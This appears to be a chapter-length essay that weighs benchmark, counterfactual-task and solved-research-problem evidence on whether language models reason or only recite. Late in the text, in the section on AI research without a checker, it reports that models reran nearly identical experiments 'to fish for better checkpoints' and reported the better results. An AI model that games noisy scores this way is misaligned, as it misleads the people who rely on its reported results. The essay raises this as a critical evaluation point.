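Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, have the same problem. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that test questions and their solutions leak into training text, and that developers tune their models to climb the rankings. GPT-4, for example, did much worse on programming-contest problems that were not in its training data than its reported scores suggested. They add that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people reach their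 answers. For example, the designer of a memory test for people can assume that nobody taking it has read the whole internet.

### Sums with the rules changed

An easy way to test for memorisation is to change the rules of a familiar task so that the memorised answer is wrong. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, use the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", where the sum in each example is one too high. A model trained only to predict text follows the examples and answers 12, although "8 + 3 =" is almost always followed by 11 on the web. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that this one prompt is evidence against the parrot view.

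It does refute the crudest version, that the model prints whatever usually follows the last few symbols. But 12 is a likely continuation of the whole prompt, so a critic can still say that the model is predicting likely text. The prompt is also a flawed test because 12 already appears in it, so a program that copied numbers at random from earlier in the line would sometimes be right. A better test would apply the same rule to many sums whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

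Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a larger version of this test with sums in unfamiliar bases. In base 9 the digits go from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. So 47 + 36 is 84, because seven plus six makes one nine with four left over. A model that ignores the instruction and adds as usual answers 83. Wu and colleagues chose sums on which the bases disagree, so ordinary addition would score zero. They told GPT-4 to think step by step, and got these results:

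| Base | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 14.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 9.1% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 might have failed because it misread the instruction. To check, Wu and colleagues asked it simple questions about each base, such as which number follows a given one. It got 90% of these right in base 9, so misreading the instruction explains only a small part of the gap.

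On two-digit sums, GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. If it had a general routine for carrying, with the base as a setting, its scores should have been similar in every base, so the gap looks like an effect of what was in the training text. But it also got some sums right outside base 10, which it should not have done if it had only memorised ordinary sums. Giving it 16 worked examples more than doubled its score in base 9, so it could carry out the steps fairly reliably once the prompt had laid them out.

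The same drop appeared across the study's 11 tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of a set of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when list positions were numbered from one instead of zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite. They also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones.

These scores are out of date. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report that the weakness on altered tasks persisted in o1 and DeepSeek-R1, early models trained to write out long chains of working. But Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, models proved famous open conjectures. A high score on addition in base 9 is also weaker evidence of a general method than it would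 have been in 2023, because newer models may have been trained on similar problems. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for example, reuses addition in bases 8 to 16 as a dataset and prints solved examples.

### Renamed blocks, ciphers and kiwis

Changing the rules may make a task harder as well as less familiar. Another approach keeps the rules and changes only the words.

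Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Valmeekam and colleagues, whose results Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues summarise, gave it to people and to models. People found a working plan for 78% of the problems, and GPT-4, the best model, found one for 35.6%. The researchers then renamed everything, so that picking up a block became "attack", for example, and stacking one on another became "overcome". This version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same moves with the same effects, so any plan for the original works after translation. GPT-4 solved none of the renamed problems without an example and 2% with one.

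That result alone suggests that GPT-4 had learned how people write about blocks and nothing about planning, but results from later models weaken this suggestion. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on problems from a planning competition, and GPT-5 solved about as many as a leading conventional planning program. Replacing the meaningful names still lowered the models' scores, but less than in earlier studies.

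A score of 52.8% on renamed problems is hard to reach by remembering block-stacking stories, because those stories don't mention attacking and overcoming. The remaining gap shows that the original names still helped. They may prompt the model to recall useful fragments of old plans, or the associations of "attack" may interfere with the renamed version. This test can't separate the two explanations, and using meaningless names would remove only the second.

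*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) kept the procedure and its wording the same and varied only the answer. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The model also did much better with a shift of 13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2.

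The researchers had predicted this kind of error from the training objective, because a system that has learned to produce probable text should favour probable answers even when the task calls for an improbable one. The objective can therefore help predict a model's mistakes, though it doesn't reveal how the model does the task. The same group later found the effect in o1-preview, which was more accurate overall. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. A system that could not decode at all would not recover 47% of the least likely messages. The pattern fits a system that decodes imperfectly and, like a person reading bad handwriting, fills in the gaps by guessing what people tend to write.

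School word problems allow finer changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), a paper from Apple, turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates so that a program could swap in new names and numbers. Scores varied from one set of numbers to the next and were mostly lower than on the originals, though the drop was very small for the best models. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65%, and even o1-preview lost about 17 points. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

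Subtracting the five kiwis looks like the result of a heuristic that every number in a word problem has a use and that "but" signals subtraction. This heuristic works in most published problems, so a model that relied on it would look the same on the original benchmark as one that worked out the situation the problem described. Adding an irrelevant remark makes it possible to tell the two models apart.

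### Translating into a language nobody speaks

All of these tests alter tasks that people already write about. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead invented languages in which the right answer looks nothing like ordinary text, and described the rules to the models in English. They wanted to test what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that token co-occurrence, surface patterns of syntax and other regularities among symbols can ultimately explain everything a model does.

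The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its working before answering), the open model OLMo 2, and a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained. None was among the strongest models of 2026. Each model produced 50 separate answers to each task, usually spread over three wordings of the prompt.

In one group of tasks, the researchers asked models for a short story under three conditions. In the baseline, they asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, they listed dozens of letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "QJ" and "VX", said that a language could be built from them, and still asked for a story in English. In the third, they gave the same list and asked for a story in that language. They then measured the share of letter pairs in each story that came from the list. For GPT-4o, the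 median share was zero in the baseline, 0.2% when they listed the pairs but asked for English, and 57% when they asked for the new language. The share also jumped for OLMo 2 and Qwen with thinking, but not for the pretrained Llama, whose stories in the two conditions with the list were statistically indistinguishable.

This rules out the idea that models just echo any odd strings in the prompt. It is weaker evidence against more sophisticated surface methods. A request that ends with "in English" is usually followed by English, and a program could satisfy the other request by stringing together pairs from the list, much as ELIZA reused its users' words.

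Another pair of tasks asked for English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". One version also asked for the extra verb to feel random and be unrelated to the real one. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the two verbs, which is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. In every model, similarity was lower when the prompt asked for unrelated verbs. This departs from a strong pattern in ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs tend to be related. But cosine similarity itself reflects which words share contexts, so a model could obey the instruction by choosing a word that scores low on that measure. The result is therefore stronger evidence against simple co-occurrence than against the surface reading as a whole.

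The translation tasks are the most demanding because they have answer keys. In the easier one, the prompt describes two made-up languages that share verb endings but give them different meanings. In language A, "-qw" marks the past, while in language B it marks the future and "-jx" marks the past. So "qtoqw", which means "smiled" in A, becomes "qtojx" in B, and a model that copies the word unchanged has written "will smile". The word order also changes, and B expresses family relations as steps back in time, so John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John".

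In the harder task, the output contains only digits and punctuation. Zero is the space between words, 3 is a pronoun, 7 is a male parent, 8 is a cat and 9 is the verb "to be". A 5 makes a pronoun or parent female but puts a verb in the past, 4 makes a pronoun possessive, 6 makes any other word possessive, and an exclamation mark stands for a good feeling. "Her mother's cat was happy" then comes out as

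354 0 756 0 8 0 95!

without the gaps, followed by a dash to end the sentence. The prompt contains no translated example and writes its numbers as words, so there is nothing to copy.

On the easier task, every model's answers were closer to the key than random strings. On the harder task, the researchers scored each answer by how many short runs of characters it shared with the key, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Median scores were 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama. On both tasks, some answers matched the key exactly.

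Random strings are a weak comparison for the easier task, because the untranslated sentence already contains the name "Mary" and the verb roots that belong in the answer. A program that copied its input would also beat random strings, so comparing the answers with the input would have been a stricter control. The digit task doesn't have this problem. Its full two-sentence answer has 26 characters drawn from 13 symbols, and the chance of typing it at random is about one in 10²⁹. No one thinks that models type at random, though, and a program from the 1960s could produce the answer if a programmer had written the substitutions into it. Nobody wrote them into Qwen, which was given the rules as a paragraph of English and had to turn them into a procedure and carry it out.

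Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the answers could have come from the training text. They searched eight large text collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They then gave the translation prompts to a program that predicts the next token from exact matches in those collections. This program comes close to implementing the strong parrot hypothesis. In 12 variations, its top prediction was a token from the right answer only once.

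The study succeeds as an existence proof. One kind of behaviour that surface patterns can't plausibly explain is enough to refute a claim about all behaviour, and the digit translations provide it. Zimmerman and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that have only been pretrained, but the evidence for this is thinner. Llama failed the digit task and did not separate the two story prompts, so the remaining evidence comes from the verbs and a comparison with random strings. The researchers do not claim that any of the models understands language as people do, and they leave open what the models represent internally.

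### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that models trained to reason at length fail completely on hard enough puzzles. The paper came from Apple and shares several authors with *GSM-Symbolic*. It used puzzles because a program can generate them at any size and check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

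The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On easy puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, both failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could make around a hundred correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong within a few moves on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 to solve. The researchers suggested that the larger river crossings are rare on the web, which would suggest that Claude was relying on memory.

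Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as an author and which Lawsen later said had begun as a joke. Two of its objections were serious. One was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of travellers cannot all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The scoring still counted the models' failure to solve them as a failure of reasoning. The other objection was that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than the models could produce.

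The table below gives figures for the second objection, assuming ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a solver would finish without error if it had a 1% chance of making a mistake on each move and never corrected itself.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
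| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

The models' output limit of about 64,000 tokens makes 15 disks impossible but leaves ample room for eight, where Claude's accuracy had already fallen steeply. The limit therefore can't explain the start of the collapse, but a small, constant error rate can, as the last column shows. A solver that uses the correct method and gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve five disks but almost never ten. A constant error rate would not explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles, though a solver that stopped when the list of moves got too long might.

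Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it. This shows that the scoring failed to separate knowing the method from writing out thousands of lines. But it is poor evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could easily have memorised.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the experiments with these objections in mind. When the impossible river crossings were left out, the models solved large puzzles with more than 100 pairs without difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages. The original river-crossing failure was therefore due to a mistake in the test. The Tower of Hanoi result shows a real limit of models from early 2025, which could not follow a known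 procedure accurately for hundreds of steps, but it doesn't show that their shorter chains of reasoning were an illusion.

### Context-directed extrapolation

Some models do well on altered tasks, but less well than on familiar ones. This fits neither the parrot view nor the view that models reason as people do. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues propose a position in between, context-directed extrapolation, in which a model learns regularities, or "priors", from its training data. The prompt determines which priors the model applies, and the model extends them to the new case. In the sum with one added, the two examples steer the model away from ordinary addition and towards a variant of it. After later training on instructions, a plain request can steer the model without examples.

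Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues borrow a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding to applying and beyond. On this scale, a student who can explain what a verb is and pick out examples understands verbs. A linguist who works out the parts of speech in an undescribed language is applying that knowledge, because nobody has said which generalisation to use. They hold that language models reach "understanding" in this modest sense but not "applying".

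If this position is right, models should do worse as a task moves away from what is common in the training data, which fits the results in unusual number bases. They should also pass famous tests but fail similar, less familiar ones. Models passed the well-known Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. But on a test that asks children to spot a social blunder, such as telling a host who has baked an apple pie that you can't stand apple pie, the best models in one study scored 0.40, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. A pretrained model should also accomplish little without examples in its prompt, and training a model to write out its reasoning should help it find the right priors without giving it a new kind of ability.

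The last prediction has held up worst. The blunder test used models that were already old in 2025, and reasoning models have since made large gains on renamed planning problems and in mathematics. Defenders can answer that newer models also have more data to extrapolate from, including solutions rewarded during reinforcement learning. But if "training data" includes a model's own successful attempts at problems, any ability it acquired through practice counts as extrapolation by definition.

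Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say what evidence would change their minds. They would count a success as "applying" if memory was not the likely explanation and context-directed extrapolation could not account for it either. The first condition is reasonable, but the second is a problem unless someone specifies beforehand how far extrapolation can go. For example, a critic who had to predict the result on the invented languages might well have said that no prior covers kinship as steps back in time or cats as the digit 8. After seeing the result, the same critic can say that the model extrapolated from cipher puzzles and grammar books. No result could then refute the position, which has the same weakness as the reach reading when nobody defines "close".

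A stricter, falsifiable version might be that accuracy in any number base depends on how often the base appears in the training data, even after allowing for the number of digits and carries. A model that added equally well in bases 10, 9 and 23, with no examples and without running code, would refute it. GPT-4's results from 2023 support this version, at least for two-digit sums. Context-directed extrapolation describes that generation of models better than either slogan. But the description is less informative about method than it seems to be, since "extending a regularity to a new case" describes both a loose analogy and a general algorithm for carrying digits.

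### What a failure proves

A model's failure on an altered test is evidence against an ability, but the strength of that evidence also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the failure is without the ability than with it. If a system with the ability would often fail for some other reason, the failure is weak evidence.

Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who loses the thread of a long sentence has not forgotten English grammar. Millière and Buckner observe that sceptics usually apply the distinction to models to argue that good performance doesn't prove competence. The same distinction means a model may be competent even when it performs badly.

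Tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, are a good example. In a standard version, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model must say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Ullman (2023) then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model often still answered "chocolate". Ullman took this as a sign that it had no theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study by Pi and colleagues (2025) on the source of such errors. When the prompt stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. In those cases, the model could work out the belief from what the person had seen, but had failed to infer that the person could see through the bag.

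This suggests that anyone who blames a failure on something other than a lack of ability should be able to remove the obstacle and see the score recover. Spelling out what transparency means corrected many of the popcorn errors, and giving 16 worked examples corrected most of the sums in base 9. Letting models answer in stages did not restore their scores on the Tower of Hanoi. But the aid must not supply the ability being tested, as the worked examples in base 9 may do. Recovery there shows that the model can follow a method it is given, but doesn't show that it would have found the method without help.

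People fail on similar items. Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse at arithmetic in an unfamiliar base if they had to hurry, but would get the right answers given enough time. Time doesn't always help, though. In 1980, French researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of these children, 76 worked out an age from the numbers, much as the models used the five small kiwis in their calculations. Adults have trouble when premises or conclusions clash with their beliefs. In an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. GPT-4's accuracy on the logic problems in *Reasoning or Reciting?* fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. The sizes of these drops aren't comparable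 because the two experiments used different arguments, but few would conclude from the human results that people can't reason.

The schoolchildren could add, and most of them presumably knew that goats have nothing to do with a captain's age. They used a heuristic anyway, because it usually works on school problems. A system can have an ability and also a shortcut that it sometimes uses instead, so a wrong answer shows only that it used the shortcut that time.

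## Solved research problems as evidence

If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have copied the answer from its training text. In 2026, models solved several famous open problems in mathematics. But a model could solve such a problem without much reasoning. It could combine published methods, get a person's help with the hard parts, or make an enormous number of attempts while a program rejects the wrong ones.

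### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking a grid until a longer distance became the unit. Two points with whole-number coordinates can be √65 apart in 16 directions, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the numbers in each sum can be swapped and can be positive or negative. Dividing all coordinates by √65 turns these distances into 1. In a large grid, nearly every point then has 16 partners, which makes about 8n pairs. Using 1,105, which is 65 × 17, gives 32 directions but needs a bigger grid, so the number of pairs per point grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and more exactly that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)),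 where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid points correspond to a number system called the Gaussian integers, and he got more pairs by using more and more primes in that one system. The model's proof keeps the primes fixed, uses an endless sequence of larger and larger number systems, and projects their points onto the plane. Letting the number systems grow was the new step, but in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. For example, a theorem from the 1960s supplies the endless sequence, and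 other mathematicians had already built sequences with suitable primes.

Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explains why people missed this step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. This gives the same bound as the original grid whichever system is picked, so the calculation contains no sign that changing the system could help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size, without success. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the size increase, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

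So the proof recombines known methods, and the remaining question is how hard the combination was to find. In the same collection, Tim Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, the second to generalise the best known construction, and the third, which Sawin proposed, to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. An expert might need more, but Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short. Each extra bit only doubles the number of possible lists, so a search can find a short one. A 20-bit list is one of about a million.

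Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought (the working it writes before answering), reports that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample. He says that when it reached the crucial idea, it developed that idea methodically into a proof. The search seems to have been guided by some sense of which ideas were promising. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published only a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't easily measure how much the model searched.

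Human steering explains very little in this case. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and it produced the argument in one go. People helped only with the later write-up.

Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the announcement leaves out all the times AI has offered a wrong proof. OpenAI had run the model on a collection of Erdős problems. As a hypothetical example, a model with a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems would solve at least one 95% of the time. Wood's point is a good reason not to infer that the model is reliable. It has less bearing on how the model found this proof, because trying 300 problems doesn't make a correct argument of several pages likely to appear by luck.

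### A map that can't be reversed

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps. These turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be reversed by subtracting x² from the second number. Calculus shows that a polynomial map can be reversed near any point where a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed as a whole.

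In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers into three numbers and has a determinant of −2 everywhere. But it sends three different points to the same place, so the output doesn't determine the input. Its third formula is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. It is also 0 at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), and each of the other two formulas also gives the same value at all three points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program.

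The model can't have recalled a published counterexample, because none had been published. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude objected to the question and insisted that nobody had found a counterexample (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

Blind search is nearly as implausible. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that the formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18. For it to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while each of the three formulas has only 120 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Even if every coefficient were limited to −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

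Guided search is still a possible explanation. Someone who guessed that a counterexample would have a certain symmetry could try far fewer maps, and a computer can test each one almost immediately. People also had some part in the result, since the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map.

After the announcement, mathematicians found a geometric reason why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so the multiplication can't be reversed as a whole. It can be reversed locally, because after a small change to the polynomials it is still clear which factor was the original. Tao gets the counterexample by restricting this multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional slice. The map would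 be the same whether Fable used this idea or manipulated formulas until the unwanted terms cancelled.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. It states that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of 1/2. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, along with a generalised version that covers many related functions.

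Alpöge described his and Claude's contributions in a four-page note. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous statement in an easier area of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested a length of the square root of X, where X is a quantity in the argument that can be as large as one likes. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

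Again, the model could not have recalled the answer, but a human may have steered it. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a post on the blog Off the Kuff, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing Alpöge and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but the model may also have improved in the meantime.

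Nobody can yet say how much of the proof recombines known methods. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both already known, which suggests that the proof made a new connection. The Turkish broadcaster NTV reported that Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that probably no human had been close to finding this proof. If he is right, the connection was far from obvious.

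### The model and the system around it

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean's checker is a conventional program with fixed rules, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts it with "fuzzy and statistical" AI models. The proof therefore came from a system made up of a mathematician, a language model and a checker.

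Other systems contained many copies of a model. In the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, about 60 copies ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs, according to a passage from Anthropic that a user quoted on Hacker News. In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, or about a century of combined running time, according to the Turkish news site Mynet.

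A checker makes large numbers of attempts useful. If each independent attempt has a probability p of producing a correct proof, the probability of at least one correct proof in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability p that an attempt produces a correct proof is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and the checker can pick it out from thousands of wrong ones. A model that is wrong 99.9% of the time can therefore be part of a system that never publishes an error. But if p is one in 10³⁰, the chance of getting a correct proof in 10,000 attempts is only one in 10²⁶, so the checker will almost certainly have none to find.

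Checking each step along the way can shorten the search further. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten candidates for each. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a program that could identify the right candidate every time would need to examine only 1,000 candidates. Lean can't do this, because it only rejects steps that don't follow. It would accept an endless list of correct sums, even if none of them helped prove the theorem. The model, or the person steering it, still has to choose the steps that lead towards the theorem.

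| Result | What people supplied | What caught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | The problem, from a collection | Mathematicians who read the proof |
| Jacobian | The question, and perhaps further guidance | A short calculation |
| Riemann | The approach and continued steering | Lean |

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these problems, but the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a language model can do on its own. OpenAI's model received a problem and returned a correct argument, without a proof checker to filter its attempts or a mathematician to choose the approach.

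### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. The research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The human method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, was too recent to be in either model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training and borrowed techniques. Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, achieved 2%, which was too little to count as an improvement.

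Both models reran almost identical experiments and reported the better results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Scores in machine learning vary by chance from run to run, so a useless method looks good if someone tries it often enough. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. More attempts at a noisy score therefore make the system more likely to report a false success, whereas more attempts with Lean make it more likely to find a correct proof.

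Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably memorised the human paper. These still fell short of its results, so failing to think of the idea can't fully explain the shortfall. The models also had trouble running experiments and interpreting the results.

Epoch AI's second test used tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. These weaknesses are roughly what we would expect under context-directed extrapolation, the view that a model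 extends whichever learned regularities the prompt calls up.

These failures show that solving a famous problem is poor evidence of a general ability to do research, though they don't mean the mathematical results were luck. Mathematics suits current models unusually well because developers can reward correct answers automatically during training and a system can check its work while solving a problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, similarly criticizes benchmarks for AI research for mostly using tasks where success is easy to verify.

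### Proof and explanation

Mathematicians want to know more than whether a statement is true. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, but the Hindustan Times quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, as saying that "we really wanted to know why it was true". Frank Calegari, a number theorist in Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it have become two different things. The New Indian Express quotes a harsher remark from Tao, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", and he compared the method to strip-mining.

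The complaint applies much less to the other two results. Alon and colleagues condensed the unit distance proof to a few pages, and Bloom, Sawin and others then used similar techniques on another open problem from Erdős. Tao could explain most of the Jacobian counterexample within days. The Riemann proof has no readable version yet. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admitted that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

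None of this shows what the model understood. A lecturer can understand a proof that baffles every student in the room. Conversely, a program that listed all valid proofs in order of length would, given impossibly many years, print the shortest proof of any provable theorem. Mathematicians might learn a great deal from that proof, but the program would have understood nothing. Similarly, 17 million untidy lines may come from a system that blundered its way to the end, or from one that could keep track of more than any person can.

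A better test would be to question the model about the proof. If it understood the argument, it should be able to predict which steps could be removed, which related statements the same method would prove, and where the method would fail. Mathematicians could then check the answers.

### What remains of the two readings

The reach reading, which limits a model to tasks close to its training data, is false if "close" means that the text already contained the answer. The text did contain most of the ingredients for the unit distance proof. But if "close" only means that, the limit isn't special to models, because people also build most of their proofs from published ingredients.

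Gowers's list of hints could be used to define "close", which the reach reading leaves undefined. A critic could set a maximum length in advance and claim that models working alone will find only proofs that an expert could reconstruct from a list within that limit. The unit distance proof is compatible with a fairly low limit. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related problem of Erdős's, would need a much longer list because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. The list for the Riemann proof is probably longer still. But Alpöge supplied some of the hints himself, so the proof is stronger evidence against a low limit for people and models working together than against a low limit for models alone.

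The first of the surface reading's two parts, that a model uses only facts about which words occur together, is now very hard to believe. A method like that could produce text that looks like a proof, but nearly all such text would contain mistakes, and the unit distance proof was produced without a checker to remove them. A system that can work out what follows from its own steps is far more likely to produce a valid proof of an open conjecture than one that uses only those facts.

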